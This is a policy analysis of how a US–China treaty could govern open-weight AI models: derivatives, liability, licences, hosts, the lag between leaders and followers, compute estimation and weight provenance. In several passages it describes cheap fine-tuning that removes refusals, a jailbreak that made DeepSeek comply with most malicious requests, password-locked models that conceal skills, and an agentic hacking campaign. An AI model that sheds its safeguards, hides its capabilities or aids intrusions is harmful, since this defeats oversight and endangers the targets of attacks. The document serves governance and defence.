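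On the other hand, many of the derivatives are hardly new models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises the summer report, reports 28,531 Qwen copies that people had merely converted to one popular file format. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), 85.6 per cent of models on the site have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, while 1.5 per cent account for 99.2 per cent of all downloads. An inspector who looked only at that 1.5 per cent would still have about 44,000 repositories to check. That might be enough to learn what most people use, but an attacker needs only one copy, which could be among the rarely downloaded models.

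The same report found that most American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Some of these were only conversions for a particular chip. Anysphere made much bigger changes to Kimi to build Composer 2. The company did not mention Kimi when it launched the model in March 2026, and confirmed the connection after a user noticed it. Lee Robinson of Anysphere said at the time that only about a quarter of the computation used to make the finished model came from the base. The Straits Times reported in November that SpaceX, which has since bought Anysphere, did not immediately answer questions about the model.

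### Removing a model's safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo that training while keeping most of the model's abilities. Pranav Gade and colleagues did this in 2023 to a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200. The model already contains the dangerous knowledge, so the modifier doesn't have to teach it.

Modified copies are easy to find. On 28 October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed about 3.2 million public models, and several of the most popular that day had names indicating that someone had removed their restrictions. Two of these had more than a million downloads each. Many users of these copies probably want erotic fiction or franker answers about politics, and one person or program can account for many downloads. But if a government approved a model's release because the model refused to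 help hackers, someone else could remove that refusal the same week.

### Who answers for a derivative

In its July 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission treats anyone who modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. If the modifier can't find out how much computation the original took, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models that pose systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others.

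The one-third threshold is high. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Fine-tuning leaves N unchanged, so to reach the threshold a modifier has to train on a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For DeepSeek-V3 that is 4.9 trillion tokens, nearly as many as Ai2 used to train Olmo 3 from scratch, and the training would cost about $1.8 million at DeepSeek's chip price. A modifier who used 100 million tokens would be at about a fifty-thousandth of the threshold.

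| Derivative | Added computation as a share of the original | Over a third? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning V3 on 100 million tokens | 0.0007% | No |
| DeepSeek's R1, from V3 | About 5% | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern-S1, from Qwen | About 18% | No |
| Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3, from a Z.ai model | Up to 65% | Possibly |
| Anysphere's Composer 2, from Kimi | About 300%, by Anysphere's account | Yes |

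The INTELLECT-3 figure assumes that its chips ran at 40 per cent of peak speed for the whole two months, which is high for reinforcement learning. So the rule misses nearly all of the 170,000 Qwen derivatives, but it may cover a few commercial products that changed the base model most. It also misses the $200 job that removes a model's safeguards, because the amount of computation used in a modification is a poor measure of its danger.

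California's SB 1047, which did not become law, would have put more of the burden on the original developer. A copy of a covered model fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have remained a derivative of that model, and the developer would have had to take reasonable care that such copies did not cause critical harm. The original developer is easy to find, supplied nearly all of the copy's ability, and has the last chance to withhold the model. But it cannot see what strangers do with the weights, and a company that had to be responsible for every copy would probably stop releasing weights.

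Someone who deliberately makes a dangerous copy of a model is the obvious person to blame, and ordinary criminal law can deal with them if the police can find them. But many uploaders use pseudonyms and may live in countries that have signed no agreement. The website hosting the file can take it down, even though it neither built nor changed the model.

States would have to divide these duties between them. If Composer 2 breached a treaty, China could say that an American company did three-quarters of the work, and the United States could say that Moonshot supplied the base model. The treaty could settle this in advance by making each government responsible for weights first published from its territory, and for people on its territory who add a forbidden capability to someone else's model. China would be responsible for Kimi and the United States for Anysphere's changes to it. Under a promise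 of effort, a government would also have to tell its hosting services to remove forbidden copies when it learned about them, but it would not have to guarantee that nobody kept one.

### Licences

A developer can attach licence conditions to its weights, but these deter only people who care about being sued. Although Meta's Llama licence prohibited military use, Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an early Llama model. Meta called the use unauthorised, but it had no way to switch the model off.

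Moonshot's licence for its Kimi K2 models requires less. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name prominently. That might help a government trace large commercial derivatives, but it doesn't restrict what they can do. Many Qwen models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use and grants copyright permission irrevocably. Even if Beijing ordered Alibaba to withdraw that permission, Alibaba could not lawfully withdraw it from people who had kept to the terms. Meta has moved the same way, releasing its 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer under an Apache licence without the restrictions it once placed on Llama.

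### Model hosts

Hosts have more practical control, because most people get their models from a few websites. In 2022 one of them, Hugging Face, blocked downloads of a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, but people had already saved copies. Removal works best against casual users. Mistral released its first model in 2023 through a torrent, which lets thousands of computers share a file with no central host, and a criminal could distribute a banned model the same way.

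Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion, including up to $1 billion to retain its staff. In a filing with the American financial regulator, Nvidia committed to letting users keep uploading and downloading models of their choosing, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face*. The sale needs regulatory approval. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* reported on 4 December 2026 that Nvidia still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027.

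Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could make the main host easier for Washington to influence, since Nvidia needs export licences and has signed the White House accord. But Nvidia profits when more people run their own models, and it has published over 500 of its own on the site. Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models* notes that Nvidia also signed the industry letter against broad restrictions on open weights, whose signatories accept that developers have less control after release. Nvidia is unlikely to remove models voluntarily, and an American law requiring it to do so would face free-speech challenges.

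China's main equivalent is ModelScope, which Alibaba launched in 2022. People in mainland China have been unable to reach Hugging Face without a workaround since 2023, so Chinese developers commonly post their weights on both sites. If only the US or only the Chinese government ordered a file removed, it would stay up on the other country's site. An agreement between the two governments could cover both. Alibaba would then be removing copies of its own Qwen models as well as its rivals' models.

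### Making a model safer before release

Since a modifier can undo a model's refusals, some researchers have tried leaving out dangerous knowledge instead. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering out text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They first used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, then a small model to judge the flagged ones. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the training computation.

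The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and did about as well as unfiltered ones on everything else. They also resisted attempts to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of related text, whereas safeguards added after training had failed against attacks less than a tenth that size. That is a big improvement, but the largest attack would take only about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or nine hours on one H100, so an attacker with good source material and $20 could go further than the researchers did.

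The filtered models could still use the missing information when somebody supplied it in the prompt, so a model with a search engine might look it up. Filtering for biology may also be easier than filtering for hacking, because hacking draws on the same programming skills that paying customers want. Tencent and Moonshot both reduced their models' cyber abilities this autumn, but outsiders do not yet know how well those reductions survive fine-tuning.

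A follow-up from January 2026, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, suggests that the method may work better on larger models. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and removed individual tokens rather than whole documents. In their largest model, filtering reduced medical ability as much as cutting the training computation about 7,000-fold would have. But that model had under 2 billion parameters, about a thousandth as many as Qwen4-Max, and nobody seems to have published a similar test on a leading open model.

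OpenAI took a different approach with gpt-oss. Before the company released the weights in August 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues there tried to make the model as dangerous as they could for *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained it to refuse less, to solve biology problems using a web browser and to break into practice computer systems. The modified model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both biology and cybersecurity. It was only slightly better at biology than existing open models. OpenAI counted these results among its reasons for releasing the weights.

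A treaty could require this test of every developer, since it measures what a capable modifier could achieve instead of whether the original model refuses harmful requests. However, OpenAI was testing its own model, and it used existing open models as the comparison. If each new model is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of approved releases can add up to a large increase in danger, so a treaty would need a fixed limit. The results can also go out of date, because people find better ways to use a model after its release.

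### The attacks with DeepSeek

CrowdStrike's October report describes attackers making better use of a language model without any known change to its weights. A group it calls Vapor Panda, which it links to China, attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, using a program called ARTEX. The program gives a language model tools and splits an intrusion into tasks for several agents. It ran mainly on a DeepSeek model while a human gave instructions in Chinese.

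The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the attackers could issue over 1,500 commands an hour, compared with up to 40 for a person typing. The damage is less certain. CrowdStrike told another publication that the attackers compromised about 140 targets, but in its report it confirmed what they did after breaking in for only nine targets.

None of the published accounts establishes whether the group downloaded DeepSeek's weights or used the company's online service. The difference matters for a promise of restraint because DeepSeek could close an account but would have no control over a private copy. Running a private copy would have been affordable. One intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens, and a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters would need roughly 10^20 FLOP to process them. A rented server with eight H200s could do that in about nine hours, for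 about $150.

Charles Li of the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 says Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has "very low cyber guardrails". TeamT5 had seen no attacks using Kimi K3 by August and thought the model was too expensive for hackers to run, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. Hackers can misuse closed models too, and TeamT5 caught a group using Anthropic's Claude Code inside a Taiwanese company. If Vapor Panda works for the Chinese state, as CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers implied, Beijing would be responsible for its own conduct and could not blame a careless developer.

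The developer of ARTEX, an AI hacking framework, withdrew the code in October because of misuse. Copies, including a commercial edition, still circulate, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

### The last release and the next one

There is very strong evidence that a state cannot recall published weights, since neither Meta's licence nor Hugging Face's removals brought back the copies people already had. Governments can still make an old model harder to find and more expensive to run at scale, which would stop some people, but they could not honestly promise that the model was gone.

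A state can make promises about a developer's next release, because the developer holds the only authorised copies until it uploads the model, but the evidence that the state could keep those promises is weaker. The leak of Meta's first Llama model shows that weights can get out before a developer decides to publish them. Officials would therefore have to check the developer's security as well as the model, and test what others could turn the model into by modifying it. OpenAI has shown that such a test is possible, but no government is known to have used one to block an open release.

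## Whether developers behind the frontier must be bound too

A test before each release could stop OpenAI or Anthropic from publishing a dangerous model. But if a treaty bound only the leading developers, a trailing one could train an equally dangerous model some months later and publish it. Negotiators would need to know how long the lag is, and whether it would stay the same once the leaders stopped.

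### How far behind the followers are

Most of the careful measurements come from three organisations. Epoch AI compares open models with closed ones across many benchmarks, and its *Open-weight models* lists later results on narrower skills. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026.

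| Comparison | Measured by | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, many benchmarks, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Open and closed models, hacking, July 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Open and closed models, hacking, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| Open and closed models, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | Epoch AI | About 7 months |
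| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields, May 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months |
| Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |

Epoch AI's four-month figure depends on a lenient definition of catching up. For each day, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for error in the scores, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as level if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of those recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap of 8 points on its index was also about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

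The choice of tests makes a bigger difference. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was about two months behind. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and some were not public. V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on one set of competition mathematics problems, against 100 per cent for GPT-5.5. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 44 per cent against 78. Developers can practise on public tests, and the questions can leak into their training data. Epoch AI also warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed ones.

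CAISI combined its results using a method like those used to score exams. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ again converts any number into one between 0 and 1. CAISI rescaled the abilities so that an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro got 800 points and GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

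A small difference in scores can therefore hide a large difference in ability, especially on a test that the best models have nearly mastered. Bloomberg Intelligence reported in October that Chinese models trailed American ones by a record low of 3 per cent, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The figure came from scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single leaderboard, LiveBench. It does not mean that China had only 3 per cent of the way left to go, or that its lag had shortened.

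Even an accurate lag may understate how far behind a follower is, because it is measured from the date a leading company releases a model. If Anthropic has kept a stronger model private for three months, the follower is three months further behind what exists. A lag also measures how long ago a leader was at the follower's current level, which doesn't show how far ahead the leaders are now. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found in June that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best closed model scored 60.

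Other features of the tests understate what people can do with an open model. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also gave each model the same number of tokens, although their prices differ widely. A 100-million-token attempt at one simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude.

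Nobody knows yet how long the followers will take to match the big improvement in hacking that AISI saw in two American models in April 2026. The institute says its July result cannot predict this. The Decoder reports that when AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3 jointly, it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, as Washington restricts chip rental and American companies block distillation. For the skills that matter most to a treaty, six to eight months is probably a better estimate of the lag than four.

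### How fast training gets cheaper

Followers catch up partly because each capability takes less computation every year. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) compared over 200 results showing how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard texts. They fitted an equation relating accuracy to model size, training data and year to estimate how much less computation later models needed for the same accuracy. The computation needed halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months. That is roughly a threefold fall each year, the rate MIRI assumes in its draft treaty.

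Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the fall was about sixfold a year, with a wide range, based on scores on many benchmarks instead of text prediction alone. MIRI's Aaron Scher estimated 16- to 60-fold a year for developers matching a capability that somebody else already has. His rate is much higher partly because it includes everything that helps a follower, such as better data and distillation.

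If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, it takes log 10 / log r years to fall tenfold. The table applies this formula to a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today.

| Yearly fall | Time until it needs 10^25 FLOP | Computation needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 6-fold (Epoch AI) | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
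| 16-fold (Scher's low estimate) | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 60-fold (Scher's high estimate) | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP |

A tenfold saving would cut the cost of the chips for a 100-day run from about $900 million to $90 million, which many more companies could raise. They might be able to do so within a year or only after two, depending on which estimate is right.

Small developers may benefit less than these averages suggest. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main inventions of 2012 to 2023. Together, those inventions reduced the computation needed by a factor of less than 10, and the researchers estimated that others they had not tested reduced it by less than another factor of 10. Earlier estimates put the total reduction over the period at 22,000-fold. Most of the difference came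 from inventions that help more as models get bigger, above all the transformer, whose advantage over the design it replaced grew with the amount of computation.

A saving of less than 100-fold over 11 years is less than 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a developer of small models would wait at least five and a half years for a tenfold saving. But the experiments only cover training methods up to 2023, so they leave out most of the gains small models have since made from distillation and reinforcement learning. The results suggest that a treaty should not assume one rate for every size of model, but they are weaker evidence that small developers will stay harmless.

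### Why the leaders would want everyone bound

Suppose the leading developers stop for two years while a follower seven months behind carries on at its old speed. The follower catches up in month seven and spends the other 17 months building models stronger than any that exist today. A different company builds each new capability, which arrives only seven months later than it would have without the pause, a delay equal to the follower's lag.

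The leaders can foresee this, which is why Amodei would slow down only as much as American companies' lead allows. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, took a stricter view. He said that the US was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counted (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*). A president who agreed with him would not sign a promise that let DeepSeek keep developing its models.

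A longer measured lead might not change such a president's mind. Qian argues that many Americans discount the benchmarks and point to China's other strengths, such as its electricity supply and its researchers. She thinks these strengths matter little during a pause. Abundant electricity cannot replace missing chips, and of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. But if she is right that many Americans discount the benchmarks, American leaders would want China's developers bound however large the lag was.

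### What followers gain when others go first

ChinaTalk also gives the counterargument that followers move fast partly because they distil the leaders' models and can see which ideas work. Epoch AI compares a proven idea to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after one had shown it was possible. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other developers built their own within months, some using several times less computation. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

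If the leaders stopped, the followers would have no new examples to learn from. They would have to search for the next big idea themselves, with less computing power for experiments. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important innovations of the past decade, including the transformer and reasoning models.

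The followers could still make progress on their own. MiniMax and Z.ai use more of their computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so they do a good deal of their own research. American developers have adopted DeepSeek's more efficient methods. Some of the leaders' staff might also take their knowledge to companies that were still allowed to build AI. The followers would probably slow down, but it is hard to say by how much.

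### A model of a frozen leader

A simple model shows what would follow from different answers. It assumes that:

- the leaders stop improving in month zero but keep selling their current models
- one follower starts L months behind and has been moving as fast as the leaders
- a share a of its speed comes from its own work and stays constant
- the rest comes from following the leaders, and shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap

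If g is the remaining gap in months, the follower closes it at a speed of

a + (1 − a) × g/L

months of progress per month. At the start g equals L, so the speed is 1, the same as before the pause. When the follower draws level, g is zero and only a is left. The time it takes to get there is

L × ln(1/a) / (1 − a)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Share of speed from own work | 4 months behind | 7 months behind | 9 months behind |
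|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 months | 7 months | 9 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months |
| 25% | 7 months | 13 months | 17 months |
| 10% | 10 months | 18 months | 23 months |

So the follower catches up within two years in every case, even if 90 per cent of its speed comes from the leaders. As long as its own research makes any progress, binding only the leaders cannot keep them ahead for long.

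The model's results are more encouraging for the world as a whole. A follower that starts seven months behind and gets a quarter of its speed from its own work catches up with the paused leaders after 13 months. By the end of a two-year pause, it is ahead of them by just under three months of progress at the old pace, whereas the leaders would have advanced by 24 months without the pause. A government worried mainly about how dangerous the strongest AI system is might accept that result, but one worried mainly about who owns the system would not. If the follower's speed came entirely from its own work, it would finish 17 months ahead and the pause would have achieved much less.

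Nobody has measured a, and it would probably not stay constant. Investors might invest heavily in the only companies still making progress, or tighter chip controls might leave those companies short of chips. Tom's Hardware's nine-month estimate would be useful evidence if it came true, but it covers the loss of both chips and teachers, so it could not show how much each loss contributes.

The efficiency estimates are a rough check on the model. A follower limited to 10^25 FLOP would need 2.1 years to match a frozen 10^26 FLOP model if the compute required kept falling threefold a year, and 1.3 years if it fell sixfold. Those waits are near the slow end of the table or beyond it. They could be longer, because the estimates come from years in which the leaders were inventing and often publishing new methods. But a follower that bought more chips would not need the full saving and could catch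 up sooner.

### Ways to bind the followers

One option is a compute threshold that falls every year. The treaty could start at 10^26 FLOP and divide the limit by an agreed number each January, so that the largest permitted run always produced a model of about the same ability. That number is hard to choose. Suppose negotiators pick 3, but the compute needed for a given ability actually falls by a factor of 16 each year. After two years, developers could still use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a model that would take about 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP today, or 28 times the original limit. If negotiators pick 16 and the true factor is 3, they will ban many harmless models.

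A fast schedule would also soon restrict developers nobody meant to regulate. At a sixfold fall, the limit after two years would be below the compute that DeepSeek used for V3 and the Swiss universities used for Apertus. At 16-fold, it would be below what Ai2 used for Olmo 3, and 750 H100s could exceed it in just over two weeks. At 60-fold, it would be about the size of *Agora*'s run, which used mostly gaming chips. Gundlach's results suggest that the limit should fall more slowly as it gets lower, but no published estimate is precise enough to write into a treaty as a formula. The two governments could instead let the limit fall at a modest rate by default and have a joint technical panel revise it, as long as neither government could block every revision.

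Governments could also accept a short delay, bind only the leaders and spend the time on repairs. AISI sees the followers' lag behind the frontier as a chance for defenders to prepare before the same hacking skills become available without safeguards. A pause would lengthen that period if the followers slowed down, and in the model it lasts between 4 and 23 months. Software companies could fix many flaws in a year, but they would also have to get the fixes to users faster. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 used public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. A delay is less useful against dangers that no update can remove, such as help with a biological weapon.

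The remaining option is to limit capability directly by banning the release of any model that passes certain tests. Such a rule needs no estimate of efficiency, and it applies to followers only when they get close to the limit. A test could look something like AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps across about 20 machines and which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. The computing for ten attempts by GLM-5.2 cost about $460, which even a start-up could afford.

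The result is harder to interpret. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. If the problem was planning, better software around the model might get it further. The simulated network also has no staff trying to stop the attack, so a model that completed the attack might still fail against a well-defended company. Since DeepSeek's tests and CAISI's differed by six months in where they placed the same model, the treaty would have to specify the tests and keep the questions secret from developers.

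A capability limit also comes too late to prevent training. The two governments could pair it with a compute threshold for reporting, much as Heim and Koessler suggest. Even with a fairly low threshold, most university groups would have to do little more than file a form.

The level of the limit would matter most to Beijing. If each developer had to stop where it stood, Chinese companies would stay six to eight months behind for as long as the treaty lasted. A common ceiling at the leaders' current level would let DeepSeek and Moonshot catch up but go no further. That would be easier for China to accept and harder for the United States, which would have to give up its lead in return for an assurance that nobody would overtake it.

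## What public releases reveal about whether a country is keeping its promise

A shared limit would reassure Washington only if it could tell when a Chinese developer had exceeded it. Chinese companies already provide some evidence voluntarily by releasing open models that anyone in the United States can download and test. A released model provides good evidence of what it can do, weaker evidence of how much computation went into training it, and no evidence about models the developer has kept private.

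### What a download shows

An open-weight release comes with a small configuration file that a computer uses to assemble the model. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) cites Kimi K3's file to show that the model has 93 layers. In 24 of them the model can look back over the whole text, and in the other 69 it keeps a running summary of fixed size. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters in total and 896 sub-networks, called "experts", of which the model uses 16 at a time. Anyone with the files can check these numbers, and Moonshot could hardly falsify them, because the model would not run if they were wrong.

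Outsiders have to test a model to find out what it can do, and having the weights makes the tests more trustworthy. CAISI ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro on cloud chips instead of sending its questions to DeepSeek, so the company couldn't see the private questions or substitute another model. CAISI first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check it had set the model up properly.

A developer might also train a model to hide a skill. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). The skill appeared only if the prompt contained a password, but fine-tuning on a few good examples often brought it back. A tester with the weights can fine-tune a model this way, but a customer who pays for access usually can't.

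If the two governments had agreed a pause, testers could ask a model about recent events. A model that has learned the result of an election in May 2027 must have had some training after it. But testers couldn't tell from this whether that training was a forbidden run or a few hours of fine-tuning on news reports.

### Estimating the computation behind V4 Pro

The weights contain no record of how much computation produced them. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three ways to work it out: from the chips and time used, from the size of the model and its training data, or from its test scores. The second way suits V4 Pro best. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that makes

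6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is nearly three times the figure for V3 and just below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. When a developer has published the inputs, Epoch AI's 90 per cent range runs from a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. For V4 Pro the range is 3.2 × 10^24 to 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model could be above or below the European threshold but is probably well below California's threshold of 10^26.

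For a model like OpenAI's GPT-4, whose developer disclosed neither figure, the margin of error is a factor of 31 in either direction. If V4 Pro's developer had disclosed as little, the same central estimate would range from 3.1 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and nobody could tell whether the model had broken a 10^26 limit.

Anyone who downloads V4 Pro can check that it has 49 billion active parameters, but only DeepSeek can confirm that it was trained on 33 trillion tokens. If the company had used 340 trillion, the files would be the same size, but the training compute would be 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's range allows for missing or ambiguous details, but not for deliberate misreporting. DeepSeek had little reason to lie in 2026, but a developer bound by a limit on training compute would have a reason to.

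Outsiders cannot count the training tokens, because most Chinese developers keep their training data and code private, as ChinaTalk notes. They also cannot reliably infer the training data from the model. Michael Duan and colleagues tested several methods of detecting whether a particular text was in a model's training data in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). In most cases the methods did barely better than guessing.

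As with Grok 4, the rule of thumb also misses later training. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then taught a single model to imitate them. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which Qian cites, estimates that by late 2026 later training at OpenAI and Anthropic will take about eight times as much computing power as the first stage. If DeepSeek had divided its computation in that ratio, V4 Pro's total would be about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, close to California's threshold. It probably didn't, since it has far fewer chips and the estimate covers whole companies, not single models. But leaving out later training could easily make the total too low by more than a factor of three.

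Test scores are a poor check on the total computation used to train a model. Epoch AI can estimate a new model's total by comparing its scores with those of models whose computation is known, but this works only if the models are about equally efficient. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the base version of a newer model matches V4 Pro's in the company's own tests, although it uses 8 or 16 billion parameters per token instead of 49 billion. If DeepSeek trained both on the same number of tokens, the newer one took between a sixth and a third of the computation, but an estimate from scores alone would give both the same total.

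Chip records would help more. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that developers get 15 to 35 per cent of an H800's peak speed in the first stage of training. On that assumption, DeepSeek would have needed about 3,200 to 7,600 H800s for 100 days to do the training it declared, and ten times as many to reach 10^26 FLOP. Counting the chips could therefore rule out the larger run, as with V3.

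### Government tests of Chinese models

The American government has tested Chinese open models several times, though never to check compliance with a treaty. In September 2025 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

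Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, announced these results as proof that "American AI dominates". Beijing would not accept a referee who made such statements. But some of CAISI's findings have favored DeepSeek. In 2025 it found the company's models more expensive to use than a comparable American one, but in May 2026 it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Chinese laboratories can also repeat CAISI's public tests on the same weights, but not its private tests.

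DeepSeek estimated that V4 Pro was three to six months behind the leaders in reasoning, not far from CAISI's overall estimate of eight months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as an American model released six months earlier, but in hacking it matched one released only four months earlier. A treaty inspector who relied on the overall score would therefore have underestimated GLM-5.2's ability in hacking, the more dangerous skill. AISI also found in its tests that open models had narrowed the gap in hacking during the year, as Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465*.

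The most detailed published test of hacking in a Chinese model is the joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI / CAISI (2026). The two institutes published it on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the weights were due. They used two tests:

- ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 24 per cent. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, whereas the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.
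- In the simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do.

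Ten attempts are too few to enforce a limit. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 45 per cent, and seven in ten with anything from 35 to 93 per cent. If a treaty banned models that completed the attack more than 40 times in 100, the result would not show whether K3 exceeded the limit. The testers could fix this by making more attempts. A bigger limitation was that Moonshot's hosting arrangements restricted which tests they could run. K3's overall hacking score therefore came from ExploitBench alone and had a wider margin of error than the other models' scores.

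### Tracing where a model came from

If a treaty made each government responsible for weights first published from its territory, inspectors would have to trace derivatives to their origin, because someone could rename a Chinese model and claim to have trained it in Texas. Inspectors could start by comparing architectures. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* finds the same arrangement of layers in Kimi K3 as in an earlier Moonshot model with a 58th of the parameters. But a rival can copy a published design and train its own model from scratch, so a matching design is weak evidence of shared weights.

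Comparing the weights themselves works better. Training starts from random weights, and two models that start from different ones end up with unrelated weights even if they learn from the same text. A fine-tuned copy's weights stay close to its parent's. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), by Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford, compares the similarity of two models' weights before and after shuffling the order of one model's internal units. Shuffling doesn't change what the model does, but it destroys any match inherited from a common parent. If the two models were trained independently, the chance that the original pair would be more similar than all of 99 shuffled versions is 1 in 100.

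The Stanford team tried this on all 210 pairs among 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair. They also built a second test for disguised copies, which matches the models' internal activity. It worked in their experiments, even after they retrained individual layers from scratch, but it has no exact error rate.

Cruder comparisons of model weights can start disputes that nobody can settle. In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro model and one of Alibaba's Qwen models, based on the spread of the weights in each layer. Huawei denied having built on Qwen, and critics replied that the same measure gave high scores for other pairs of models.

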